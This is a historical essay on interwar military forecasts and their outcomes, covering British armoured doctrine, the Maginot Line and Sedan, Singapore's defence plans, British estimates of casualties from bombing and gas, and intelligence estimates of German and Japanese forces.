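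British results improved as the army returned to the methods of 1918. Before Second Alamein, Bernard Montgomery had his infantry, gunners and tank crews rehearse together. The battle began with heavy fire on enemy guns, and the infantry then advanced behind a moving barrage toward limited objectives. Montgomery had predicted that the battle would last 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties, and both estimates were nearly right.

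### Testing the case

The tactical part of Kuo's case is strong because commanders on both sides made similar points. Rommel observed that British armored divisions, unlike his own, "consisted of armour throughout". Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, partly blamed the defeat at Gazala on the tanks' failure to work with infantry and artillery.

It is less clear that the whole British army had adopted this way of fighting. *Interwar* quotes Milne as saying after an exercise in 1927 that "it is the co-operation of all necessary arms that wins battles". Kuo quotes him that same year as expecting a mobile force to stay entirely armored, because infantry would be a liability. 1914-1918-online concludes that the British decided to use tanks alongside the other arms. Both views have some support, since the army built slow, heavily armored tanks to accompany infantry and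 fast ones for its armored divisions. Those divisions had little infantry, which is better evidence for Kuo's view than speeches are.

Alaric Searle offers another explanation for the unbalanced divisions. He argues that the army mechanized the cavalry as a compromise with officers attached to their horses and way of life, and that this delayed a balanced armored force. Kuo replies that most cavalry officers wanted mechanization to succeed. Some historians blame the cavalry tradition for the reckless tank charges, but units from the old Royal Tank Corps fought in much the same way.

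Britain also started late. *Interwar* reports that by September 1939 Germany had built 3,890 armored vehicles and Britain had built 146, though the British figure apparently leaves out light tanks. Kuo answers that the Germans had even less experience with tanks before 1935 and that British monthly production had overtaken Germany's by August 1939. Even so, the late start left British crews and gunners less time to train together.

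Too much else changed in 1942 to prove that the old methods caused the later victories. The British received better American tanks and a more powerful anti-tank gun. At the end of June Rommel lost one of his best intelligence sources, the intercepted reports of an American officer in Cairo. The front at El Alamein also lay between the sea and a depression that tanks could hardly cross. Neither army could easily go around the other, so even a commander who favored fast tanks would have had to fight a set-piece battle there.

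Kuo leaves out the British victory over the Italians in the winter of 1940–41, partly on the grounds that the 7th Armoured Division took part in only a few minor skirmishes. But in February 1941 the division sent a column across the desert to Beda Fomm, which cut off the retreating Italian army and helped capture about 25,000 men. Weak Italian tanks and low morale explain much of this success, but the battle shows that British armored forces could sometimes do what their supporters had promised. The force that first blocked the road included infantry and artillery as well as armored cars, which fits Kuo's view of what the armored divisions lacked.

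The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of why Germany did better. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that innovation is most likely to do harm when a state's commitments exceed its resources. The earlier paper says Germany faced only a milder, temporary gap. Yet the Versailles limits left the German army of the 1920s much weaker than its likely enemies. By most measures, the gap between its commitments and resources was at least as wide as Britain's.

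## Fortified positions: the Maginot Line and Singapore

In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a belt of forts along its German border. In May 1940 German tanks went around it and crossed the Meuse. Less than two years later, a Japanese army captured the British naval base at Singapore by advancing overland from the north. France and Britain had each built fortifications based on a forecast of how the enemy would attack, and fortifications are harder to revise than a written plan.

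### Why France built the Line and where it ended

France wanted forts on its German border to protect industry, stop a sudden attack while the army mobilized, and hold the border with fewer men. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany had occupied the region that produced three-quarters of France's iron ore during the First World War. The industry of Alsace and Lorraine, which France recovered in 1918, also lay close to the border. The French army needed two to three weeks to mobilize, and Germany had about 70 million people to France's 39 million. Marshals Foch and Joffre, two of France's leading commanders in the war, also wanted the forts as bases for offensives into Germany.

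The planners also wanted the forts to make the losses from a direct attack so high that Germany would probably have to come through Belgium, where France could fight outside its own territory and with allies.

According to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*, the French parliament voted 2.9 billion francs in 1930 for four years of work, but the cost had doubled by 1940. The main stretch ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to the Rhine. It had 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts, according to Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?*. The largest fort, Hackenberg, cost more than 170 million francs without its weapons. About a thousand men lived there, and railways carried their supplies through tunnels up to 315 feet underground. Machine-gun posts covered the Rhine, and other forts guarded the Italian border.

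The continuous works ended about 12 miles east of Sedan. The French fortified only a few points from there to the sea, mainly because they intended to fight in Belgium. Belgium was an ally from 1920 until 1936, and a fortified line along its border would have left it on the German side. A battle on that border would also have endangered France's main industrial region, just behind it. After Belgium returned to neutrality, the French still planned to advance into it, though they could no longer count on its cooperation before a German attack.

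### Three verdicts on the Line

The forts mostly held in 1940. In May the Germans captured La Ferté, the small fort at the western end, and its entire crew of just over a hundred died. Passmore calls it the weakest link in a weaker extension of the Line, since it had only machine guns and anti-tank guns. In June the German armies broke through farther west and surrounded the Line from behind. They took several more small forts but none of the large artillery forts before the armistice. In the south, the forts held off an Italian invasion, according to a book review in Small Wars Journal. The encyclopedia article *Maginot Line* notes that the remaining garrisons could still defend themselves, but that this was pointless because the Germans were overrunning the rest of France.

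It is therefore wrong to say that the Line failed because German tanks broke through it. The historian Clayton Donnell, quoted in History Hit's *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line*, argues that it did its job by preventing an attack along the traditional invasion routes and giving France time to mobilize. His first point is convincing, since the Germans put their main effort elsewhere and left one army group to hold the front opposite the forts. His second is less convincing because most of the German army was in Poland when France mobilized in September 1939, so the forts never had to stop the sudden attack that the French had feared.

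Critics also fault the Line for using up money and troops. Porch (2022) writes in *France in the Age of Total War* that it absorbed a large share of the defense budget in the 1930s. But from 1936 the left-wing Popular Front government also paid for one of the largest tank forces in the world. By then the factories were slowing rearmament at least as much as the budget was. Their machine tools were 20 years old on average, compared with seven in Germany. The forts may have done more harm in the early 1930s, when budget cuts curtailed a plan to motorize part of the infantry and cavalry.

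The case that the Line tied up too many troops is stronger. Passmore reports that nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on it at any given time during the war, although it was meant to save manpower. In May 1940 General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the armies facing Germany, was reluctant to move men from behind the Line. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* suggests that he feared an attack through Switzerland.

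Porch thinks the Line also gave the French public a false sense of security. But Passmore rejects the idea that a "Maginot mentality" caused the defeat, because the advance into Belgium, in which the generals lost their best troops, owed much to officers who disliked staying on the defensive.

### Prételat's exercise

The French high command thought the Ardennes forest and the Meuse River protected the area around Sedan. It estimated that the Germans would need five to nine days to get through the forest and about two weeks to reach and attack the river line.

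In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the Second Army in a war, tested this assumption in a map exercise. He imagined a German attack through the Ardennes by seven divisions, four of them motorized, with two tank brigades. The French defenses collapsed. Prételat concluded that the Germans could reach the Meuse in 60 hours and cross it in another day. In 1940 they reached it in about 57 hours, and infantry crossed the next day.

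Few interwar forecasts were so accurate, but other officers accused Prételat of pessimism, and some questioned whether to publish the result because it might damage morale. The exercise showed that the terrain would not delay an attack for as long as the French were relying on it to. They could have strengthened Sedan in response, even without expecting the main attack there. The exercise could not show that Germany would choose this route. The German army had no such plan in 1938, and when it did attack, it used a much stronger armored force than Prételat had imagined.

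The French army was slow to improve its border defenses. Prételat drew up improvements in April 1939, but work had barely started when war broke out. The army then approved more fortifications around Sedan, but a severe winter prevented builders from pouring concrete. In March 1940 General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, received a report that the defenses there were "entirely inadequate". The next month General Charles Huntziger, who now commanded the Second Army, asked for four more divisions to work on them, and his superiors refused.

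By 10 May there were 103 bunkers around Sedan, many of them unfinished. The division holding the sector consisted mostly of reservists over 30 and had spent more time building than training. One lieutenant received 15 days' confinement for ordering practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry. German specialists studying aerial photographs had noticed that many apparent strongpoints were empty shells, which helped Guderian win support for attacking there.

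French headquarters still gave some thought to a German attack at Sedan. In *Le désastre de mai 1940*, Marty, a former staff officer, recalled that in late April 1940 he had to study a possible German invasion of Belgium and the Netherlands with its main effort there. He was writing years later, and a study begun two weeks before the attack could hardly have changed the plan.

### Gamelin's advance to Breda

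A weak sector is less dangerous if a commander has troops nearby to reinforce it, but Gamelin's plans gradually moved those troops away. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) traces three versions of the plans, each taking the Allies farther from the French border.

| Plan | Drafted | Main position in the north | French Seventh Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaut | September 1939 | The Escaut River, meeting the Belgians at Ghent | Largely in reserve near Reims |
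| Dyle | November 1939 | From Antwerp along the Dyle River to Namur, 40 to 60 miles farther east | At the northern end of the line |
| Breda | March 1940 | The Dyle position, with an extension into the Netherlands | Sent up to 30 miles farther, toward Breda |

The trade magazine Intersec (2024) reports that Gamelin also enlarged the force going into the Low Countries, from an initial plan of ten French and five British divisions to a total of 30 by March, including his best mechanized units.

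Gamelin did this because he expected a long war in which France would be short of men, and he wanted to add 22 Belgian and ten Dutch divisions to his side. By Shuster's count he succeeded, since 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones in May. But the total included Dutch divisions that the Germans quickly overwhelmed, and the Seventh Army was about 150 miles from the main battle.

Georges had complained to Gamelin that the Breda plan took away his reserves, and warned that the Germans might make their main attack against the center of the French front. Gamelin replied that France could not abandon the Netherlands and had "to at least give a hand to the Dutch".

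Shuster mainly criticizes the Allies for preparing for one German plan and having no alternative if it changed. The criticism is fair, but their forecast was accurate for several months. Frieser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, points out that the first three German drafts, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium. Gamelin committed the Seventh Army to Breda in March, after the Germans had changed their plan.

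Keeping the army near Reims might not have saved France. A French army study, Armée de Terre's *Entraînement armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres* (2019), agrees that the plan left no significant reserve for an attack farther south, but adds that the Germans took a great risk that many of their own generals opposed. French commanders also reacted slowly. After the Germans crossed at Sedan, Georges expected them to turn southeast behind the Maginot Line when they were heading west, so he might have sent a reserve to the wrong place. Still, the French needed time most of all, and an army at Reims would have had a much shorter journey to Sedan than one on its way to Breda.

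### The main fleet to Singapore

Britain decided in 1921 to build a naval base at Singapore. It could not afford to keep a second battle fleet in Asia, so if Japan threatened war, the main fleet would sail from home waters and use the base. The garrison only had to hold out until the fleet arrived, which planners called the "period before relief".

The defense plan depended on how long the fleet would take to reach Singapore. The official despatch of Lieutenant-General Arthur Percival, who commanded in Malaya when Singapore fell, explains that the policy of 1937 still assumed the fleet would leave as soon as war with Japan began, arrive within 70 days and end any danger to the base (London Gazette, 1948). The garrison therefore needed to prepare only for attacks that Japan could complete in 70 days. FEPOW Family's *Pownall Report* explains that planners thought a sudden attack directly on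 the island most likely, because a Japanese force would have to come all the way from Japan.

The first defenses fitted that forecast. Coastal guns were the main protection against ships, and the British left Malaya's east coast undeveloped so that an invader would find it hard to move inland. As aircraft ranges increased, however, the Royal Air Force wanted airfields on that coast. The army objected that it lacked the troops to defend them and asked for a guarantee of enough modern aircraft. By 1941 there were four airfields there, three in the northern state of Kelantan. Percival judged them "quite inadequately defended", and an invader could now capture and use them.

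### Warnings from 1937 and 1938

In November 1937, Percival, then a senior staff officer in Malaya, wrote a plan from the Japanese point of view for capturing Singapore. He argued that trouble in Europe would probably prevent the British fleet from arriving within 70 days, so Japan would have time for a slower attack. It would first take airfields in southern Thailand and Kelantan, the island of Penang and British bases in Borneo, then move on Singapore. He called for more aircraft, infantry and food, and for stronger defenses in northern Malaya and in Johore, the state just across the strait from Singapore.

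His commander, Major-General William Dobbie, sent the study to the War Office. In May 1938 Dobbie wrote that an attack from the north was the greatest potential danger. He thought it could come during the northeast monsoon, and warned that "the jungle is not in most places impassable for infantry". The army later built some defenses in Johore. *A History Lesson the First Batch Did Not Get*, published by Singapore's defense ministry, says that Dobbie and his two successors were convinced of the threat from the peninsula.

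Percival had an interest in showing that he had warned London, but he attached a copy of his 1937 conclusions to the despatch. Events closely matched those conclusions. In December 1941 the Japanese landed in southern Thailand and Kelantan during the monsoon, seized the northern airfields and Penang, and advanced down the peninsula.

British planners raised the figure of 70 days. Percival dates the increase to 180 days to the summer of 1939, while the South African Military History Society describes an increase to 90 days in 1939 and to 180 in 1940. The longer wait gave Japan time to build up a base far from Singapore and come overland. In April 1940 Lieutenant-General Lionel Bond, Dobbie's successor, estimated that he needed about 40 infantry battalions to defend Malaya, which he knew Britain could not send, or 25 if the air force could keep the Japanese from establishing a base within reach.

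The fall of France made matters worse. In August 1940 the British Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that they could not send the fleet and that Japan could attack overland. They decided to hold all of Malaya, mainly with aircraft, and set a target of 336 by the end of 1941. A month later Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina, which is much closer to Malaya than Japan is. When the attack came, Malaya had only about half the aircraft the chiefs had asked for. Britain had sent the *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* instead of the main fleet, and Japanese aircraft sank both on the third day. Singapore surrendered on 15 February 1942. McCrum's *Singapore, February 1942* puts the surrender 70 days after the attack on Malaya began, which was as long as the original plan had required the garrison to hold out.

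### The guns of Singapore

Most of Singapore's heavy guns could turn to fire inland, and several shelled Japanese troops in Johore and on the island in February 1942. This contradicts the popular story that Singapore fell because its guns could fire only out to sea. The larger problem was the guns' ammunition, most of which was armor-piercing shell meant for ships and of little use against infantry. Better shells would have helped, but a few coastal batteries could not have replaced the missing aircraft and trained troops. The planners were also less foolish than the story suggests, since commanders in Malaya had for years expected an attack from the land side.

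### The missing fleet and reserve

Neither plan relied on fortifications alone. The Maginot Line could push a German attack toward Belgium, but France still needed a mobile reserve in case the attack came somewhere unexpected. Singapore had docks and fuel for a battle fleet but not the fleet itself. Both countries could send these mobile forces elsewhere, and had done so before the attacks came. France chose to use its reserve in the Netherlands, while Britain had less choice because it was already fighting Germany and Italy.

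Officers noticed both gaps in time to object but lacked the authority to fill them. Georges could not keep an army that Gamelin wanted at Breda, and Percival could not order ships to Singapore. Extending the period before relief to 180 days gave a more realistic estimate of when the fleet could arrive, but the garrison then needed enough troops and aircraft to fight alone for six months, and Britain never supplied them. The Americans in the Philippines similarly had a fortified harbor but no fleet able to reach it.

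## Extrapolated forecasts of casualties from bombing and gas

Officials preparing Britain for air attack relied on an estimate of 50 casualties for every ton of bombs, much as the planners at Singapore relied on an estimate of 70 days for the fleet to arrive. The casualty estimate came from a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918, but by 1937 most of the senior civil officials who used it did not know its origin.

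### How fifty became the rule

*The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of British social policy in the Second World War, describes how the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, used German raids in the First World War to forecast casualties from bombing. The Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. The rate was much higher in the airplane raids on London in 1917–18, at 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff thought it "fair to assume" that bombing densely populated areas would cause 50 casualties per ton, one-third of them deaths.

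It made sense to use London's rate for London, but the rate was based on little evidence. Titmuss criticizes the calculation in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The sixteen night raids killed 270 people and injured 818. One bomb on a printing works, where people were sheltering in the basement, caused 123 of these casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130, and a rush to a shelter caused 28. The Air Staff divided the total by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons. With the later tonnage, and without the casualties from the shells and the rush, the rate falls to about 38 casualties per ton.

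A fixed multiplier for casualties per ton also could not hold through a long attack, because each new ton would fall on fewer people as residents fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere.

Meanwhile, the Air Staff kept raising its estimate of the bomb tonnage. In 1924 it expected 100 tons on London on the first day, 75 on the second and 50 a day after that. Airminded's *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, a review by the historian Brett Holman of a book on British air strategy, reports that these figures led to a forecast of nearly 80,000 casualties in London in the first month. By 1934 the estimate was 150 tons a day. In 1937 the planners expected Germany to have a future force of 1,710 bombers, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. After subtracting a third for attacks on France and more for weather, losses and British defenses, they forecast 644 tons a day by April 1939. They also thought the Germans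 might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. In March 1939 the Air Ministry raised its estimate of the daily average to 700 tons for the first fortnight.

The people who made these estimates knew how speculative they were, but the departments that used them, such as the Ministry of Health, had no means of checking the Air Staff's figures.

### One number in many plans

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence considered how much the state might owe civilians for deaths and injuries. It assumed that an attack would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000, and it put the cost at £120 million. At 50 casualties per ton, this implies 600 tons of bombs a day.

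Other departments made similar calculations. In 1938–39 the Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office estimated that coffins would require 20 million square feet of timber a month, so it considered mass burials in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Another committee used a second multiplier from the First World War, £35,000 of damage per ton of bombs, and concluded that bombing might destroy £550 million of property in three weeks, about 5 percent of all buildings and their contents in Britain.

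In 1938 a group of leading London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculates that, on the government's figures, this would have meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. Most of these estimates depended on the same forecasts of bomb tonnage and casualties, so they were weaker confirmation of one another than an official who saw them all might have thought.

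The Spanish Civil War let officials check the multiplier, and at first they raised it. According to reports from Barcelona, 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in March 1938, so the Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office began to plan for 72 casualties per ton. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons had caused about 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the other departments ever saw these figures.

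### The forecast and the result

If German bombers had dropped 700 tons a day for 60 days, at 50 casualties per ton, they would have caused 2.1 million casualties. This calculation combines two separate official assumptions. The 700 tons a day applied only to the first fortnight, and the 60 days came from the earlier study of compensation. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman made a similar calculation, using 3,500 tons for the first day and counting only the dead and seriously wounded. He also got just over two million, though he thinks 700 tons a day for so long may be too high.

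About 71,000 metric tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom during the entire war, according to *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history. Hansard records a minister telling Parliament that enemy action had killed 57,468 civilians and put 79,178 in hospital by 30 September 1944. That is about two casualties per ton, which makes the multiplier look 25 times too high.

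But this comparison exaggerates the error, mainly because the Air Staff meant its multiplier for crowded cities, while two per ton is a national average. The casualty count also excludes about 150,000 people with slight injuries, who are listed in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, another of Titmuss's appendices. The count stops months before the end of the war, while the tonnage covers all of it, but this matters little because the final casualty totals were only slightly higher.

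| Raids | Who counts as a casualty | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1914–18 | Killed and injured | 16 |
| London, sixteen night raids, 1917–18 | Killed and injured | 52 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | Killed and injured | 71 |
| Barcelona, nearly the whole civil war | Killed and injured | 17 |
| Large British cities, night raids, 1940–41 | Killed and injured | 15–20 |
| United Kingdom, 1939–45 | Killed and injured | 4 |
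| United Kingdom, 1939–45 | Killed and hospitalized | 2 |

*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter by Titmuss, gives the rate for large cities, which is the fairest comparison with the forecast. Measured against that rate, the multiplier was about three times too high.

The tonnage forecast was further off. At 700 tons a day, London would have received 42,000 tons in 60 days, but by British estimates it received about 8,200 in 1940 and 1941 together. For seven heavy raids, the Germans claimed to have dropped about 2.7 times the British figure. If the German figures were right, the tonnage forecast was less wrong and the casualties-per-ton multiplier was more wrong, because the same number of casualties came from more bombs.

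Part of the tonnage error came from overestimating the German bomber force. The Air Staff also expected an all-out attack at the start of the war. *The Opening Phase*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's home defense, finds no evidence that the German high command had even provisional plans for one in September 1939, when nearly half its air force was in Poland. A year later the Germans were flying from captured airfields in France and the Low Countries, much closer to London than the bases in Germany that the British had assumed, but they still did not sustain anything near 700 tons a day. German records show 7,160 tons of high explosive aimed at London in October 1940, about 230 tons a day.

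The error in casualties per ton is harder to explain. Titmuss blames the uncritical use of old data and a lack of research on explosives, which the government had been unwilling to fund. He also thinks that protective measures saved lives. If so, the forecast contributed to its own error, because fear of huge casualties was a reason to evacuate children and build shelters. The later Barcelona figure suggests that 50 casualties per ton was too high even without these measures, though Barcelona also had many shelters.

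Officials overestimated deaths but underestimated how many people would lose their homes. In London and other large cities, one ton of high explosive made about 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. By June 1941, bombing had driven about 2.25 million people out of their homes. The authorities had prepared much better for burials than for housing these people.

Better research alone did not solve this problem. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data on bombs to forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A government publication later stated that the great raid of November 1940 had exactly confirmed their forecast. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part, with half as many bombs as the scientists had assumed, and that the scientists had not mentioned homelessness.

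### The belief in a knock-out blow

Officials also feared a knock-out blow, a sudden air attack that would force Britain to surrender within days or weeks. The Italian general Giulio Douhet gave the best-known version of this theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that bombers should attack an enemy's main cities at the start of a war and cause so much death and disorder that the country would give up. He thought this would be more humane than another trench war because tens of thousands would die instead of millions. *Inflated by Air* (Corum 1998) describes how Douhet calculated that ten tons of bombs would destroy everything in an area 500 meters across. This would require the bombs to fall almost perfectly evenly.

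Britain had its own sources for the idea, including Sir Hugh Trenchard, who had commanded the British bombers attacking Germany in 1918. He led the RAF for a decade from 1919 and emphasized its power to strike an enemy's homeland. His force's raids in 1918 gave this view little support. Corum's figures for those on German cities come to only about two casualties per ton of bombs, though they oddly include twice as many dead as wounded.

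In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". There were good technical reasons to think so at the time. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), a talk by Holman, explains that defenders usually detected bombers only when they crossed the coast, about 50 miles from London. Bombers were getting faster, and in the 1930s fighters had only five to ten minutes to spare after climbing to the bombers' height. A late report or a bank of cloud could use up that margin. Radar later raised the warning time to between 30 and 40 minutes.

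Few people challenged the theory, partly because it was useful both to supporters of disarmament, who wanted to abolish bombers, and to supporters of a larger air force, who wanted to buy more. According to Holman's review, members of Parliament almost universally accepted it in debates on the air budget from 1919 to 1931. Most writers in the military journals did too, including army and navy officers. Corum adds that its best-known advocates were experienced military men whom the public had good reason to believe. One of the few who challenged it was the air-power writer J. M. Spaight, who agreed that bombers could destroy cities but thought this might stiffen morale.

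The evidence about morale was even weaker than the evidence about casualties. Officials knew that as many as 300,000 Londoners had taken shelter in underground stations one night in February 1918, and many of them regarded this as a sign of panic, though it was also sensible in a city with few other shelters. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) finds that people were frightened at first but then adapted. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness there.

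The same thing happened in Britain. According to a review of Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy*, mental illness did not rise dramatically during the war, suicides fell, and recorded drunkenness fell by more than half. Collier (1957) concludes in the preface to *The Defense of the United Kingdom* that bombing never seriously threatened to break the nation's will to fight.

This does not quite show what would have happened in September 1939, because Londoners had a year to prepare and smaller raids in the summer of 1940 gave people some experience before the heaviest ones began. Holman is not sure that a massive surprise attack at the start of the war would have failed so completely, though he notes that Germany did not have the forces for it.

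### Gas masks and the attack that never came

The multiplier covered only high explosive. Officials thought gas might add to the casualties, but they had no agreed figure. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department planned on the assumption that gas would make up a quarter of the bomb load, while admitting that the Germans might not use it.

Britain prepared for gas earlier and more thoroughly than for other weapons. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the department issued in 1935–36 concerned gas, and by the end of 1937 factories had made 19.5 million containers for masks. The authorities handed out masks during the Munich crisis of September 1938. The scientist J. B. S. Haldane (1938) wrote in *ARP* that no mask would save someone in a room full of pure phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War. But a good mask would protect its wearer from a concentration of one part in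 a thousand, which would probably kill an unprotected person in a single breath.

Germany never used gas against British cities, and historians give different reasons. Titmuss writes that the Home Office thought Britain was ahead of other European countries in preparing for gas, and that the Germans no doubt knew this, which would have made an attack look less worthwhile. Gardner attributes Germany's restraint to fear of retaliation, which could have deterred it even if British civilians had had no masks. Britain had both masks and the means to retaliate, so historians cannot tell from its experience which mattered more.

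Preparing for gas may have drawn attention away from fire. In 1934 Churchill told Parliament that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack, but officials still knew little about them two years later. On the night of 15 October 1940 the London region reported more than 900 fires, according to Collier's chapter *The Night Offensive Against London*. Titmuss defends the early emphasis on gas because masks gave the public something useful to do for themselves, and he thinks it was reasonable to hope people would show the same spirit against other weapons.

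### What the forecasts changed

In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia instead of going to war. Fear of bombing was strong in London that month, and hundreds of thousands of people left, according to the publisher's summary of Holman's *The Next War in the Air*. Harold Macmillan, then a member of Parliament, later wrote that people had thought of air warfare "rather as people think of nuclear warfare today". Churchill wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London".

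It is harder to show that a lower forecast would have changed the decision. Ministers had other reasons to avoid war, including unfinished air defenses, and the forecast was slightly worse a year later, when Britain did declare war. Fear of bombing probably made a settlement more attractive in 1938, but it cannot have decided the matter by itself.

Evacuation was first planned as a way to control panic. In 1931 a government committee saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London and suggested a police cordon around the city. Later plans called for 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to keep order. The expected panic never came, but moving people out of the center was still a good idea. In the main raids of 1940–41, the casualty rate in outer boroughs such as Hampstead was about a third of that in central ones. Children went to hospital with air-raid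 injuries at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributes to evacuation.

Other preparations harmed people before any bombs fell. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's history, describes how hospitals sent patients home in 1939 to free beds for air-raid casualties. The raids did not start in earnest for another year.

The forecasts did not lead Britain to build the strongest possible shelters. Many households received small, single-family Anderson shelters. *The Blitz*, a short account of the bombing, reports that many people now think deep public shelters would have been better. Titmuss's evidence suggests that household shelters had the advantage of spreading people out, so that fewer were in the path of any one bomb. Partly because officials feared mass panic, the government decided in 1937 that the first aim of air raid precautions was to maintain morale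 and the second was to protect people and property.

The forecasts did the most good in air defense. Although the RAF's official strategy was to answer bombers with bombers, Britain also developed fast fighters and a chain of radar stations. Radar grew partly out of a search for an electromagnetic "death ray". Holman argues that it was ready in time only because people worried so much about bombers and searched hard for a defense. Fighters and radar won the daylight battle of 1940. Baldwin was still largely right about the night, because the RAF had only about eight proper night-fighter squadrons that September and most German bombers reached their targets. London survived because the bombers did much less damage than he and others had expected.

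### Hamburg and Tokyo

The prewar planners were right that bombing could destroy a large part of a city. British bombers killed tens of thousands of people in Hamburg in the summer of 1943, and American bombers killed even more in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. Most of them died in fires. In Tokyo, the number of casualties per ton of bombs was higher than the Air Staff's estimate of 50.

But the forecasts concerned what Germany could do to Britain in the first weeks of a war in 1939. The German air force never had a bomber like the British Lancaster, which could carry up to ten tons, four times the load of Germany's Ju 88. The 1937 assumption also meant 10,000 deaths a day for 60 days. Holman puts the death toll of the Dresden bombing in February 1945 at about 30,000, equal to three days' deaths at that rate.

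The later raids also count against the idea of a quick surrender. Germany fought on for 21 months after Hamburg. Japan held out for five months after the great Tokyo raid, while American bombers burned many of its other cities. It surrendered only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack.

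## Intelligence estimates of rival forces

The Air Staff's forecasts of casualties in London began with an estimate of how many bombers Germany would have. War plans and war games also depended on figures for enemy forces, which small, poorly funded intelligence offices had to supply. The US Army's Military Intelligence Division shrank from 282 officers at the end of the First World War to 44 by 1922, according to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a study of American intelligence on Japan.

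### How officers made an estimate

Much of the information came from attachés, officers at an embassy who reported on the host country's forces. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American assessments of Japanese air and naval power, describes how easy this work was in the 1920s. The naval attaché in Tokyo wrote to Japan's Navy Ministry to ask how many aircraft and air stations it had, and the ministry told him. When asked about reserve personnel for its air service, the ministry replied that the number was difficult to express in figures, and a slightly embarrassed officer later explained that there were none.

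Attachés also toured dockyards. At Sasebo in 1931, the Japanese officer in charge volunteered that the navy had no effective paint to keep ships' bottoms clean. The next visit was in 1936, after Japan had decided to leave the naval treaties, and the attaché complained that he had learned nothing of value. After Japan invaded China in 1937, American officers relied mostly on newspapers, aviation magazines, official statements and chance sightings.

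Published budgets were a better source, because they listed nearly every new Japanese warship. The main exceptions were the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*, whose cost the navy hid by listing fictitious destroyers. The Americans expected the ships to have 16-inch guns and did not discover until late in the war that they had 18.1-inch ones.

Radio interception sometimes supplied missing information. In 1936 American listeners overheard the speed trials of the modernized battleship *Nagato*, which reached 25 knots, 1.5 more than the US Navy had assumed. The General Board then raised the speed it required of its next battleships. But codebreakers were short of money and staff, and in 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed the office that read foreign diplomatic messages because he thought the practice unethical. The Army and Navy did not always share what they collected with each other.

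When officers lacked information, they often assumed that a rival would think and build as they did, which intelligence specialists call mirror imaging. An estimate could go wrong because nobody had collected the facts, because analysts misread them, or because leaders did not use a sound conclusion. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks that decision makers usually made the worst mistakes in the best-known failures.

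### Britain and the German air force

In *The Ultimate Enemy*, a history of British intelligence on Nazi Germany, Wark (2010) argues that faulty assessments were crucial in shaping the policy of appeasement. British estimates of German air strength were at first too low and later too high.

In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that in a year Britain would still have nearly 50 percent more military aircraft in Europe than Germany. British air officers had assumed that the Germans would expand gradually to maintain their standards, as the RAF would have done. In March 1935 Hitler told two British ministers that Germany had already caught up. He was exaggerating, but Germany was expanding faster than the British had expected, and in May Baldwin admitted that he had been "completely wrong" about the future.

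By 1937 the planners had gone from underestimating Germany's bomber force to overestimating it. They forecast 1,710 bombers, but Germany began the war in 1939 with about 1,200, plus more than 300 dive-bombers that could not reach Britain from German airfields. The forecast was about 40 percent higher than the number of aircraft that could have attacked London.

The British misjudged the purpose of Germany's bombers more seriously than their number. Germany had built its air force largely to support campaigns on the Continent, but RAF officers assumed that Germany shared their own strategy of bombing the enemy's homeland.

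Wark's claim about appeasement is plausible for 1938, but Britain still went to war a year later. The same objection applies to the similar claim about casualty forecasts.

### Germany's view of Britain in 1939

German air intelligence officers made a similar mistake about British politics. In a 1939 assessment, they argued that panic in London and Paris over air attack had contributed directly to the Munich settlement. They also thought parliamentary government gave Britain and France less freedom to change strategy than Nazi Germany had. They concluded that a war in eastern Europe might well stay there, despite the two countries' promises. Germany attacked Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

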